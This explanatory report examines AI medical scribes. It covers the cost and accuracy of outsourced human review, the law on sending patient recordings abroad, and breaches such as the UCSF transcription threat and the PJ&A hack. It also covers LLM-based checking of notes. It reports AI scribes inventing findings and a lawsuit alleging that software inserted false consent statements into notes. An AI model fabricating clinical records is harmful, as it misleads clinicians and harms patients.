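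The table also suggests how thorough a $2.25 check can be. At the 2020 rates of $12 to $25 an hour, $2.25 buys between 5 and 11 minutes. Only at the lowest rate would a reviewer have time to read both the draft and the transcript, with none left to correct anything or do the chart preparation that ScribeEMR includes. ScribeEMR's reviewers may work faster, be paid less or have help from software, and many practices see fewer than 20 patients a day. A buyer should ask how many minutes a reviewer spends on an average note. If the answer is four minutes, the buyer should doubt that anyone reads the whole transcript.

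ScribeEMR says its service pays for itself. The company assumes that doctors spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting each AI draft. Five minutes is close to the 4.5 minutes measured in a simulation. Ten minutes per draft would add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, more than the 2.6 hours that AI scribe users in Rotenstein's study spent on all their documentation. The company also says that about eight extra visits a month would cover the fee, but adopting an AI scribe added about two a month in Rotenstein's study.

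The fee is easier to recover in saved time. At $200 an hour, $900 is worth four and a half hours of a doctor's time each month, or about 40 seconds per note. A reviewer who fixes the doses and removes the invented findings might well save the doctor that much. But a doctor who stopped reading the second half of each note would also save that much, since a full reading takes 100 seconds, and the clinic's accounts would show the same saving.

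### The evidence on quality

The best evidence for a human check comes from dictation. In a 2018 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Li Zhou and colleagues followed 217 dictated notes from two American health care organisations through three stages. The speech recognition software's output had 7.4 errors per 100 words. After professional transcriptionists corrected it against the recording, 0.4 remained, and the versions doctors signed had 0.3.

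The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors, and the doctors removed perhaps a quarter of what was left, although rounding makes the second figure very approximate. The transcriptionists' result is impressive, but they had an easier task than someone who checks an AI scribe. The doctor had dictated every word of the note, so the correct text was whatever the doctor said. A reviewer of an AI draft has to decide which parts of a wandering conversation belong in the note and whether the software has summarised them fairly. Omissions, the most common error in human audits of AI notes, rarely occur when the doctor composes the text.

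Research on human scribes mostly doesn't measure whether their notes are accurate. According to KFF Health News, studies link scribes to less time on documentation, higher job satisfaction among doctors and more patients seen, and find that patients are at least as happy. Fesmire said her scribe in India wrote more accurate and complete notes than she did, which is encouraging but is one customer's opinion.

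Vendors offer little evidence to fill the gap. One ScribeEMR article claims that studies "consistently show" that human-reviewed AI notes are better than AI-only notes, but names none of the studies. The company's other article lists its references and quotes fabrication rates for AI notes and for physicians' own notes, but not for AI notes corrected by a scribe, which is what the company sells. Scribe-X cites no studies. Augmedix's annual report gives figures for productivity and satisfaction but no error rate before or after its specialists' review. It also calls the specialists' notes the "gold standard" for tuning its language models, which assumes the notes are accurate.

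A convincing trial would randomly assign AI drafts to go to the clinician directly or through a reviewer first, and have independent assessors compare the signed notes with the recordings. A trial that assessed the reviewer's version instead would almost certainly show an improvement, but it would not detect any change in how the clinician reads the draft.

### What a reviewer outside the room cannot know

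Suppose the draft for a patient with back pain says that they walked normally, but nobody mentioned walking during the visit. A careful reviewer will see that the transcript doesn't support the statement. They cannot know whether the software invented it or the clinician watched the patient walk in and would have written the same thing, so they may delete a true finding or keep a false one.

The same problem affects diagnoses. If the clinician had doubts about one but kept them to themselves, the recording contains no trace of them.

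Offshore reviewers may also lack local knowledge, though this is a smaller obstacle. Doctors told KFF Health News that notes from foreign scribes sometimes needed small edits for differences of dialect. Fesmire's scribe once asked her what chicory was, after a visit from a patient from Louisiana. He could ask because he worked with her every day. Someone who checks notes for dozens of doctors may not be able to ask, and could mistake an unfamiliar word in a transcript for a speech recognition error.

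Reviewers can also introduce errors. ScribeEMR's reviewers bring in material from previous notes, which can be useful, but last year's medication list may be out of date. Both ScribeEMR and Augmedix promote their notes as better for billing, and a reviewer who knows that insurers like to see a certain phrase has a reason to add it whether or not the clinician did what it describes. The added phrase won't stand out to the clinician from the rest of the note.

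The remedy is for the reviewer to ask the clinician instead of guessing. For example, the reviewer can write "gait: not mentioned, please confirm" in the note, so the clinician knows which fact to supply. In Augmedix's real-time service, specialists can send such questions while the patient is still there. After a four-hour wait, the clinician may have seen ten more people, and the answer is less reliable. Questions also take up the clinician's time, which the service is supposed to save, so a vendor who promises a finished note has an incentive to ask few of them.

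### Two checks in a row

Adding a second check could do harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, roughly the rate that physicians reported at UC Davis. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a clinician who reads drafts carefully catches 60% of these errors and an outsourced reviewer catches 50%.

| Who checks 1,000 drafts, 50 of them seriously wrong | Seriously wrong notes after signing |
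|---|---|
| Clinician alone, catching 60% | 20 (2.0%) |
| Reviewer catches 50%, then the clinician signs without reading | 25 (2.5%) |
| Reviewer catches 50%, then the clinician catches 20% of the rest | 20 (2.0%) |
| Reviewer catches 50%, then the clinician catches 60% of the rest | 10 (1.0%) |

Adding a paid reviewer halves the number of bad notes if the clinician still reads as carefully as before. If the clinician stops reading, the clinic has more bad notes than it had without the reviewer. The number stays the same if the clinician catches a fifth of the errors the reviewer misses.

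The last row assumes that the reviewer and the clinician catch errors independently, but they may be good at finding the same ones. If the reviewer caught only errors that the clinician would have caught anyway, 20 bad notes would remain however carefully the clinician read, and the clinic would gain no accuracy. At the other extreme, the reviewer might catch all 20 of the errors that the clinician would have missed, leaving none.

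This is why it matters whether the reviewer has the transcript or recording. A reviewer who sees only the draft mostly finds errors that an attentive clinician would also see. Checking the draft against the transcript or recording can reveal wrong doses and test results that a clinician working from memory tends to miss, so the two checks could work well together.

The result also depends on how many errors clinicians catch to begin with. In the experiment with planted errors in replies to patients' messages, at most 35% of the doctors caught any given error. A clinician with that catch rate would leave 3.25% of notes seriously wrong. The reviewer in the example would then reduce that share even if the clinician stopped reading the notes entirely. This argument for outsourcing is uncomfortable because it is strongest where clinicians are already failing to check the notes they sign.

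Clinicians will probably read less when they know someone has already checked the draft. A reviewed draft also contains fewer errors, and people pay less attention when errors are rare. Vendors also encourage this in their marketing. Augmedix says it trains its specialists to produce notes that need "minimal clinician review", and ScribeEMR promises a "clean, ready-to-sign note". ScribeEMR says in another article that the clinician must still verify the note before signing, but a busy doctor who has just paid $900 to spend less time on notes will probably remember the promise of a ready-to-sign note better.

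Reviewers are also subject to automation bias. A reviewer who spends 11 minutes on each note gets through about 43 in an eight-hour shift, and one who spends five minutes gets through 96. Nearly all the drafts will read fluently, and most will contain no serious errors. The 50% catch rate in the example could easily be too high by the ninetieth note.

### When it is worth paying for

Outsourced review makes the most sense for long or complicated visits, visits with several speakers, and clinicians who can't open the drafts until the evening. Augmedix similarly suggested AI alone for many visits and a specialist's review for complex ones. A clinic that buys review for only some notes should label the reviewed ones, or clinicians may assume that somebody has checked the others too.

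Outsourced review makes little sense for a clinician who reads each draft before the next patient comes in. That clinician still remembers the visit, and after a four-hour wait for the corrected version they would be less likely to spot a recorded examination that never took place. The clinician could instead skim the draft straight away, correct only what they saw or thought but did not say, and leave the reviewer to compare the draft with the transcript. They would then sign the corrected version with the reviewer's changes marked. This gives each person the errors they are best placed to find, but none of the vendors described here advertises it, and it would need testing.

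Outsourced review has drawbacks beyond the price per note. Another person, often in another country, hears or reads what the patient told the doctor, and some patients object to that wherever the person is. Janis Ulevich, a retired Californian who declined her doctor's remote scribe, told KFF Health News that such conversations can be intimate. The clinic also depends on a supplier that may be losing money, as Augmedix was, or may change owners.

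Before signing a contract, a clinic should get written answers to a few questions:

- Does the reviewer have the transcript, the recording and the patient's chart?
- How many minutes does the reviewer spend on an average note, and how many notes do they check in a shift?
- Can the clinician see what the reviewer changed, and which points the reviewer could not settle?
- Who employs the reviewer, and in which country?
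- What share of serious errors does the reviewer catch, and how did the vendor measure it?

A vendor that can't answer the last question could find out fairly cheaply. It could record simulated visits, plant known errors in the drafts, and mix those drafts into the reviewers' normal work. With about 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell a useful reviewer from a poor one. The clinic should run the same test on its own clinicians, once with drafts they believe nobody has checked and once with drafts they believe a reviewer has approved. If they catch far fewer errors in the second set, the clinic will know how much of the reviewer's benefit it would lose because its clinicians check less carefully.

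## Sending patient recordings abroad: law, contracts and breaches

US federal law usually allows a clinic in Kansas to have a reviewer in Dhaka correct its draft notes. Before sending any recordings, the clinic has to find out whether its state and its patients' insurers also allow it, what its contract with the reviewing company must contain, what to tell patients, and how to check that the company keeps its promises.

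### What HIPAA requires of each company

The main federal privacy law for health information is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It applies to "covered entities", such as clinics, hospitals and insurers, and to their "business associates", the outside firms that handle identifiable patient information for them. An AI scribe vendor that processes visit recordings is a business associate, and so is a company whose reviewers correct the drafts.

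HIPAA lets a clinic share recordings with a business associate without the patient's permission, because it permits disclosures for treatment, payment and running the practice. But the two must sign a contract first. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires the business associate to protect the information, use it only as the contract allows, report any breach it becomes aware of, and make its subcontractors accept the same restrictions.

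Under the definition in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a subcontractor that receives patient information is also a business associate, with its own duties under HIPAA. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, explains that the business associate that hired the subcontractor must sign a contract with it, and the clinic does not have to. If a clinic hires an AI scribe vendor, which hires a reviewing company, which hires a staffing firm in Hyderabad, three contracts should exist, and the clinic may have seen only its own.

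HIPAA does not limit where any of these firms work. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, says that clinics may use cloud companies with servers abroad if they have the usual agreement with those companies. It warns that moving storage or other services overseas may increase the risks to the information and complicate enforcement. Clinics have to consider both problems in the security risk analysis that HIPAA requires.

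HHS can fine an American vendor, but it has little power over a staffing firm with no office or assets in the United States. McDermott's *US healthcare offshoring* (2025), a law firm's overview, says that clinics have limited recourse against a foreign vendor unless it has a substantial American presence or has agreed to binding international arbitration. Arbitration cannot make a leaked recording private again, but it can help a clinic get compensation because India, Bangladesh and most other countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The United States has no equivalent treaty for its court judgments.

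### A threat over $500

On October 7, 2003, the UCSF Medical Center received an email from a woman in Pakistan who typed up its doctors' dictation. She threatened to publish voice files and patient records online unless she received money that she said another transcriber owed her, and she attached some of the doctors' dictation. California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information From University of California-San Francisco*, a summary of a *San Francisco Chronicle* column, traces how the work reached her:

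1. UCSF hired Transcription Stat, a California company it had used for 20 years.
2. Transcription Stat passed the work to a transcriber in Florida.
3. The Florida transcriber sent it to the owner of a transcription business in Texas.
4. The Texas business owner gave it to the woman in Pakistan.

UCSF and Transcription Stat said they had not known the work would go abroad. The woman said she was owed $500. The Florida transcriber agreed to pay part of it, and the next day the woman wrote to UCSF that she had destroyed the files. UCSF said it had received no evidence that she had. American Medical News (2004) reported instead that she returned the records after she was paid. The difference hardly matters, because she could have kept a digital copy either way.

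Under today's rules, every link in that chain would need a HIPAA contract, and HHS could fine the American firms directly. The contract terms HIPAA requires would still not guarantee that UCSF heard about the last three links. UCSF went further than those terms and began revising its contracts to make transcription firms give notice before subcontracting any work.

A second threat that October came from direct employees of Heartland Information Services, an Ohio transcription firm. According to California Healthline's *Indian Workers Threaten To Expose Confidential U.S. Medical Files*, workers in Bangalore threatened by email to release patient records the company held. Heartland's chief executive said the company traced the email to an internet café and worked out which employees lived nearby. He said Indian police arrested the workers within 24 hours, and that they had taken only training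 documents and no patient information was ever at risk.

This account comes from the company, but it shows an advantage of direct employment. Heartland knew who its workers were and where they lived, whereas UCSF did not know that anyone in Pakistan had its files. The case also shows why a customer shouldn't rely on a vendor to volunteer bad news. When Heartland's chief executive testified to California lawmakers in March 2004 about how the industry protected outsourced records, he did not mention the threat, later explaining that nobody had asked.

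Transcribers and reviewers need access to patient files. Encryption protects a recording from outsiders, but not from a reviewer with permission to open it.

Nobody seems to have known how common offshore transcription was. An industry association estimated in October 2003 that 10% of American medical transcription was done abroad. Five months later the *Chronicle* put the share at up to half, according to California Healthline's *San Francisco Chronicle Examines Privacy Issues Related to Outsourced Medical Records* (2004). Neither figure can be very reliable if hospitals like UCSF did not know where their own dictation went.

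### Storage abroad and viewing from abroad

Some state laws restrict where patient records may be stored, but an offshore reviewer can work without storing anything. With a remote desktop, the recording stays on an American server, which sends the sound and a picture of the screen to the reviewer's computer. Keeping the server in the United States puts the stored files within reach of American courts and regulators, but it doesn't stop a reviewer in Dhaka from recording the sound with a phone.

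The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires clinics and other covered entities to keep the electronic health records they control physically in the United States or its territories, including records held by subcontractors and cloud companies. This requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to old and new records. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation, $25,000 for each intentional one, and $250,000 if the clinic knowingly used the information for financial gain.

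Lawyers disagree about whether someone abroad may still view the records. Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) and Hall Render's *New Texas Law on EHR Data Localization and AI* (2025) both call the act unclear on this point, while McDonald Hopkins' *S.B. 1188 Texas EHR Law* says it permits access from abroad with appropriate safeguards. The bill's history supports the permissive reading. According to Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data*, an earlier draft would have made Texans' records inaccessible to anyone outside the United States, but the legislature dropped that wording.

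The final version instead limits access to people who need the records for work in patient care, billing or administration that is part of their "employment". A reviewer on a company's payroll probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a freelancer does. The act does not define "electronic health record", so it may or may not cover a visit recording or an unsigned draft. A cautious clinic would keep recordings and drafts on American servers too. Goodwin adds that the act may apply to organisations outside Texas that handle Texans' information.

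Florida has a similar rule for providers that use certified electronic record systems. According to McDermott, they must keep any patient records they store off-site in the continental United States, its territories or Canada, and must submit an affidavit attesting to this to hold a licence. McDermott reads both states' rules as allowing access from abroad.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, can be stricter. Wisconsin prohibits its contractors and subcontractors from doing work abroad that involves access to patient information. The standard Texas contract for companies that manage Medicaid care requires them to provide all services within the United States. McDermott also lists restrictions in Arizona's Medicaid programme and executive orders against offshoring in Ohio, Missouri and New Jersey. A clinic's contract with an insurer can bind it to such terms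 even if its state has no general law against offshore review.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public insurance for older and disabled people, permits offshore work. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), makes insurers collect a signed statement, or attestation, about each offshore vendor's safeguards. This is only the word of the party that wants to send the work abroad. Aetna requires an attestation within 30 days of the start of offshore work, which includes access from abroad as well as storage. Provider Partners Health Plans requires a separate one for each offshore company, with the full address of every location. On Health Partners Plans' *Offshore Subcontractor Attestation*, the signer states whether they will audit the subcontractor every year and give CMS the results on request. A clinic has to know who its vendor's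 subcontractors are to complete such a form truthfully.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, is meant to keep large collections of Americans' data from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. For health data, "bulk" means information on more than 10,000 people within 12 months, and removing the names doesn't exempt it. A contract that gives a vendor in one of those countries access to that much health data is lawful only if the parties follow federal security requirements. Reviewers in India or Bangladesh normally fall outside the rule, but it can apply if a company or person from a listed country owns at least half of the reviewing firm. A clinic therefore needs to know who owns its subcontractors as well as where they are.

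| US rule | Storing records abroad | Viewing or listening from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Allowed with a contract | Allowed with a contract |
| Texas SB 1188 | Prohibited | Probably allowed, but lawyers disagree |
| Florida's record law | Prohibited, except in Canada | Allowed, on McDermott's reading |
| Wisconsin's state contracts | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Texas Medicaid managed care | Prohibited | Prohibited |
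| Medicare Advantage | Allowed with an attestation | Allowed with an attestation |
| Justice Department rule | Restricted for six countries | Restricted for six countries |

A clinic whose patients have different kinds of insurance may therefore be able to send recordings of some visits abroad but not others. The reviewing company has to sort the recordings before anyone opens them. The clinic can test this by submitting recordings for a few invented patients whose insurance restricts offshore review and checking where their notes end up.

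### A breach inside the United States

Keeping the work in the United States does not guarantee that patient data will be safe. Perry Johnson & Associates (PJ&A), a Nevada company that transcribes dictation for hospitals and clinics, had one of the largest American health data breaches on record. Hackers had access to its systems between March 27 and May 2, 2023, and copied patient data from April 7 to 9, according to SC Media (2024). HIPAA Journal reports that PJ&A discovered the attack on July 21 and told HHS in November that the breach affected 8,952,212 people.

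About four million of them lived in New York. *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers Impacted by Medical Company's Data Breach* (Dissent, 2023) reports that the state's attorney general issued a public warning about identity theft on November 28. By then the thieves had held the data for more than seven months. The stolen files included names, birth dates and diagnoses, and for some patients test results, medications and Social Security numbers. Later reports from PJ&A's clients added about four million people to the total, making the breach the largest in the American health sector that year, according to SC Media. Cook County Health in Chicago stopped using the company.

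The UCSF transcriber could threaten only the patients whose files she had, while PJ&A held data on millions of people in one place. A reviewing company that keeps every recording it handles would be a similar target, whether its servers are in Nevada or Dhaka.

The clinic or the AI scribe vendor can store recordings for a few months, in case a note is disputed, and let reviewers open them one at a time. The reviewing company then doesn't need its own copies. This leaves fewer places to break into, though the central store still needs protection. HIPAA Journal argues that PJ&A should have divided its network so that hackers who entered one part could reach only limited data.

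### What patients are told

HIPAA lets the clinic share a recording with a vendor, but state law may restrict making one. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. A patient may also agree to let software take notes without realising that a person might listen.

The main test of these questions so far is a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, described in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). Sharp began using the Abridge AI scribe in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, a patient, says he learned from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded his July appointment. According to the notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. According to the suit, when he complained, the clinic apologised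 and told him the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

The complaint alleges that Abridge's software inserted such consent statements automatically. If so, any clinician who read the notes could have recognised the fabrication, since clinicians know whether they asked for consent. It also alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio. According to de Marco's account, the complaint does not claim that anyone listened to Saucedo's visit or that any of those employees worked abroad.

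Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. A court would have to approve the class and find violations before it could award damages on that scale. Sharp declined to comment, and no ruling or settlement had become public by early October 2026.

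TechTarget reports that in April 2026 patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, alleging that they used Abridge without consent. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a mother's suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, in which she alleges that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its models.

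The case against Allegheny Health Network is the most relevant to human reviewers. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* reports that patients allegedly knew the clinic would use an AI tool but not that it would send the conversation to Abridge. If a court decides that mentioning "an AI tool" does not cover sending the audio to a software company, the same words probably would not cover a person listening to it.

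A preliminary ruling from August 2026 involving Otter, whose software transcribes online meetings, creates a further difficulty for vendors that learn from their reviewers' corrections. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that a vendor that only records for its customer can count as an extension of that customer under California's eavesdropping law. Because Otter allegedly kept the recordings and trained its models on them, a federal court treated it as a third party and let several claims go ahead. Courts take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so Otter may still win.

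Augmedix's managers in Dhaka said their specialists' corrections are used to train the model. Under the Otter reasoning, a vendor that does this with Californian patients would struggle to argue that it merely helps the clinic take notes. A clinic can prohibit this training in its contract, or tell patients about it and ask for their consent.

Clinicians cannot explain to patients how recordings are handled if they have not been told themselves. Several clinicians at Kaiser Permanente say the consent process for Abridge does not cover where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them or who has access, according to El Observador's *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits* (2026). Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and member of her union's bargaining committee, told the news organisation American Community Media that managers responded to her questions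 by saying the technology was compliant.

Clinicians at a clinic that uses offshore reviewers could tell patients something like this: "Software records our visit and drafts my note. A trained person in India may listen to the recording to correct the draft. You can say no to either, and it won't affect your care." This takes about fifteen seconds to say, and a lawyer would need to approve the wording in each state. Relatives and interpreters in the room should hear it too.

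Some patients will accept the software but not a person listening to their recording. The system should send these patients' drafts straight to the clinician, who needs to know that nobody else has checked them. A clinic that tells patients about its reviewers should expect more refusals, because in research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, fewer patients consented after a fuller explanation.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

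The distinction between storing and viewing data matters less in British law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, says a transfer occurs when a separate organisation abroad is given access to personal data, even if the server stays in Britain. The UK has not recognised India, Bangladesh or Pakistan as providing adequate data protection, so a British clinic that wants reviewers there would normally need to sign the regulator's standard contract, called the International Data Transfer Agreement, and assess the risks to patients.

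Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets them send personal information abroad for processing, but they remain responsible for it and must secure comparable protection, usually by contract. The federal privacy commissioner also expects them to tell people that their information may go abroad. Many clinics come under provincial health privacy laws instead, so the rules can differ by province. Quebec requires a privacy assessment before information leaves the province.

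In Australia, a clinic that discloses patient information to an overseas company is generally responsible for that company's mistakes as if they were its own. One exception is when the patient agrees to the disclosure after the clinic has explained that it will no longer be responsible. Separate legislation on My Health Record, the national electronic record, generally prohibits the system's operators and registered contractors from holding or handling its records abroad. That would cover viewing as well as storage, but it doesn't apply to notes in a clinic's own system.

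### What a contract can enforce

HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* lists the terms that HIPAA requires, but the clinic still has much to negotiate and should start with who pays if something goes wrong. McDermott recommends insurance against cyberattacks, a broad promise to cover the clinic's losses without a low cap, and an arbitration clause. A promise from an American parent company is easier to enforce than one from a foreign subsidiary, but it is worth little if the parent has no money.

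The contract should also list every company whose staff will hear or read patient information, with its owner and country, and require the clinic's approval before any change. The clinic can then refuse a subcontractor, or end the contract if it discovers an undeclared one. But the vendor can list only the firms it knows about, and UCSF's main contractor said it did not know work was going to Pakistan either. Each subcontractor therefore has to accept the same ban on passing work along. The clinic could also ask for confirmation that reviewers have been paid, since an unpaid debt led to the UCSF threat. McDermott's recommendations don't include this step, but it would take little effort.

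The contract should also forbid local copies. Software can enforce much of this ban, because a remote desktop can block downloads, printing and copying. Reviewers could still photograph the screen or record the sound. A supervised office that bans phones makes this harder, but the clinic has much less control over someone who works from home. Reviewers should also have access only to the records they need to check a draft, which may include the patient's medication and allergy lists but not ten years of psychiatric notes.

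Access logs can show which reviewer opened which recording, when, and from where, so they can reveal a reviewer who opened unassigned visits or a login from a country that is not on the list. They can't show whether the reviewer copied what they heard, or identify who opened a recording if several people share an account. The clinic should get the logs directly from its own record system or the AI scribe where possible, because a reviewing company could leave embarrassing entries out of its reports. The logs can also show how long the reviewer kept each recording or transcript open, which helps the clinic judge whether it is getting the check it pays for.

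The contract needs to give the clinic explicit audit rights, because HIPAA's standard terms open the vendor's books to HHS but not to the clinic. McDermott recommends auditing offshore subcontractors at least once a year. An auditor can check employment records, training and computer settings, and compare the people in the room with the accounts in the log. Staff can prepare for a visit arranged weeks ahead, so the contract should allow visits at short notice, including to subcontractors' offices. Few small clinics can send someone to Dhaka. They can ask for an independent security certificate, but that covers the company's general controls and doesn't show who listened to a particular patient's recording.

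HIPAA requires the vendor to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, if feasible. Recordings could therefore accumulate throughout a ten-year contract, so the clinic should set a deadline for deleting each one, such as seven days after the clinician signs the note. The vendor can automate deletion from its main system and its backups, and an auditor can test whether it works, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Unlike the email UCSF received from Pakistan, a certificate of destruction gives the clinic someone to hold responsible if the files turn up later.

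The last term is breach notice. HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days after it discovers a breach to tell the clinic. A contract can shorten that to two or three days, make the vendor pay for notifying patients, and let the clinic end the contract after a breach without proving that the vendor violated it. However, the notice period starts only when someone notices the breach. According to HIPAA Journal's dates, PJ&A took more than three months to discover the theft, and a two-day notice deadline would not have shortened that delay. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to monitor its systems for unusual downloads and to report suspected breaches before confirming them.

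## Checking without a person reading every note: software, samples and patients

A clinic that can't afford an outsourced reviewer, or can't legally share its recordings with one, can look for errors in other ways. Software can compare every draft with the transcript, an auditor can check a random sample of notes, and patients can read their own notes.

### How software checks what a note says

An automated checker first splits the note into short true-or-false statements. For example, it splits "Takes 500 mg of paracetamol for back pain that began in March" into separate statements about the drug, the dose, the reason for taking it and the month the pain began. The software then searches the transcript or the patient's chart for passages relevant to each statement. A large language model (LLM) compares the statement with those passages and gives a verdict. Researchers call a model in this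 role an LLM judge.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind from Stanford that compares each statement with the patient's chart. It retrieves up to 50 facts from the patient's other notes, then labels the statement supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a patient. According to the nursing notes, they had done it for a procedure, so the software labelled the statement not supported. A busy reader could easily have missed the error, because the patient did have septic shock and was on a ventilator.

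To test the checker, the researchers took two summaries of a hospital stay for each of 100 patients, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements. In the published results, which Fox and colleagues cite, the best version of the checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). In the 2025 preprint, clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

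The 93.2% is less impressive than it looks, because most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported and a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. When at least one clinician had labelled a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time. Their labels are therefore least reliable for the statements a checker is meant to find.

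Software is faster than human reviewers. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which a model scored a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

The chart alone is a poor reference for checking an AI scribe's note, because much of a visit note is new information. The chart can show that a patient has never taken nifedipine, but not whether their pain began in March or May. Chung's checker also treats everything in the chart as true, including old mistakes that were copied forward. The transcript covers the visit's conversation, so a clinic would ideally check the note against both the chart and the transcript.

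The check works best before the clinician edits the draft, because the software will also flag true information that the clinician adds. Chung's results show this effect, because the doctors who wrote the human summaries had information that was missing from the available charts. When the researchers split the summaries into very short statements, the checker agreed with the clinicians on 88.8% of those from AI-written summaries. For the doctors' summaries, agreement was 79.2%, even on an easier version of the task with two labels instead of three.

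### Finding what a note leaves out

Checking statements one by one can't reveal an omission, and neither can source-linked review. An alternative is to give a language model the transcript and the note and ask whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

The researchers needed notes with known omissions. They could not use clinicians' notes unaltered, because all 98 they examined differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made faulty copies. In the main test, 293 copies lacked one known fact, and 202 had one fact added or altered.

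Eight simple LLM judges then rated the faulty and repaired versions separately. A judge that guessed would rate the faulty version lower half the time. The eight judges did so for 79% to 94% of the notes with an addition or alteration, but for only 50% to 63% of those with an omission.

In a clinic, the software checks one draft and has no repaired version to compare it with. Two of the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The other six flagged fewer than 10% of the notes in either group.

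The researchers also tested a judge from their own company's commercial service, whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". It flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission and 12.1% of the complete ones. Deleting the line didn't help. Telling the model to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged to 25.6%, and the share of complete notes stayed the same. The check was still too weak to rely on. A buyer whose vendor promises an automated quality check should ask to see the instructions given to the model.

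Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to examine, so they first list the facts to look for. In one method, a model lists about 39 facts from the transcript alone, so a fluent draft can't influence the list. Further steps remove duplicates and unsupported items and grade each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. The software then looks for each fact in the note and flags the note if a critical one is missing. A clinician can do much the same by recalling the main points of a visit before opening the draft.

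The second method puts the listing and checking into one long prompt and gives the model time to reason.

| Method | Notes with any omission flagged | Notes missing a critical fact flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fact list | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods are clearly better than asking an open question, but even the single prompt missed four in ten notes that lacked a critical fact. Of the 57 omissions where the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else, the first method caught none and the second caught four. A doctor who finds the fact in the wrong section may not mind, but one who reads only the plan will miss it.

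The separate fact list is also poor at finding fabrications, because a note can include an invented symptom and still contain every fact on the list. A clinic that uses the list needs to check each statement in the note as well.

People may not have the same blind spot for omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that in the experiment with planted errors in replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, and the experiment had only four faulty drafts, so the evidence is weak.

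### Letting software add the missing facts

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, go further and have the software repair the draft. Their method, coverage-directed revision, works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the medical concepts in the transcript and the remarks that mention each one.
2. A model lists the concepts already in the draft.
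3. The software marks a concept as missing if the draft contains neither its name nor a close enough match.
4. A model receives the draft and up to two quotations for each missing concept, and must add a short sentence for every concept that the quotations support.

The researchers tried this on 45 rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated doctor's visits, with drafts from four language models. They measured recall, the share of the content in the clinician's own note that also appears in the AI note. Recall rose in every comparison, by up to 5.59 percentage points on one measure and 7.08 on another.

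A method that mostly adds text should raise recall, but higher recall doesn't show that the additions belong in the note. The software doesn't filter the missing concepts by importance. The therapists in the study wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken and presumably left out a lot on purpose. Clinicians already complain that AI drafts are too long.

The two-quotation limit could also put an error into a correct draft. If a clinician mentions a thumb splint twice and later decides against it, a good draft leaves the splint out. The software would mark it as missing and quote the two early remarks, and the model might then add that the patient received a splint. Showing the clinician the list of missing concepts and letting them choose which to add would be safer, though it takes time.

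### Mistakes that drafter and checker share

A checker that relies on the transcript can't catch speech recognition errors such as "do" for "don't". A clinic could run the audio through a second speech recognition program and check where the two transcripts differ on a drug, a number or a negative. Neither Chung's team nor Fox's tested this, and the comparison would miss any word on which both programs made the same error.

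The drafter and the checker may also be the same language model. In Chung's preprint, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote the AI summaries, split them into statements and judged each statement. A model that gets a remark wrong while drafting may well get it wrong again while checking. Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee a different model, because both companies may use the same one. The clinic has to ask which model each product runs on, and ask again after updates.

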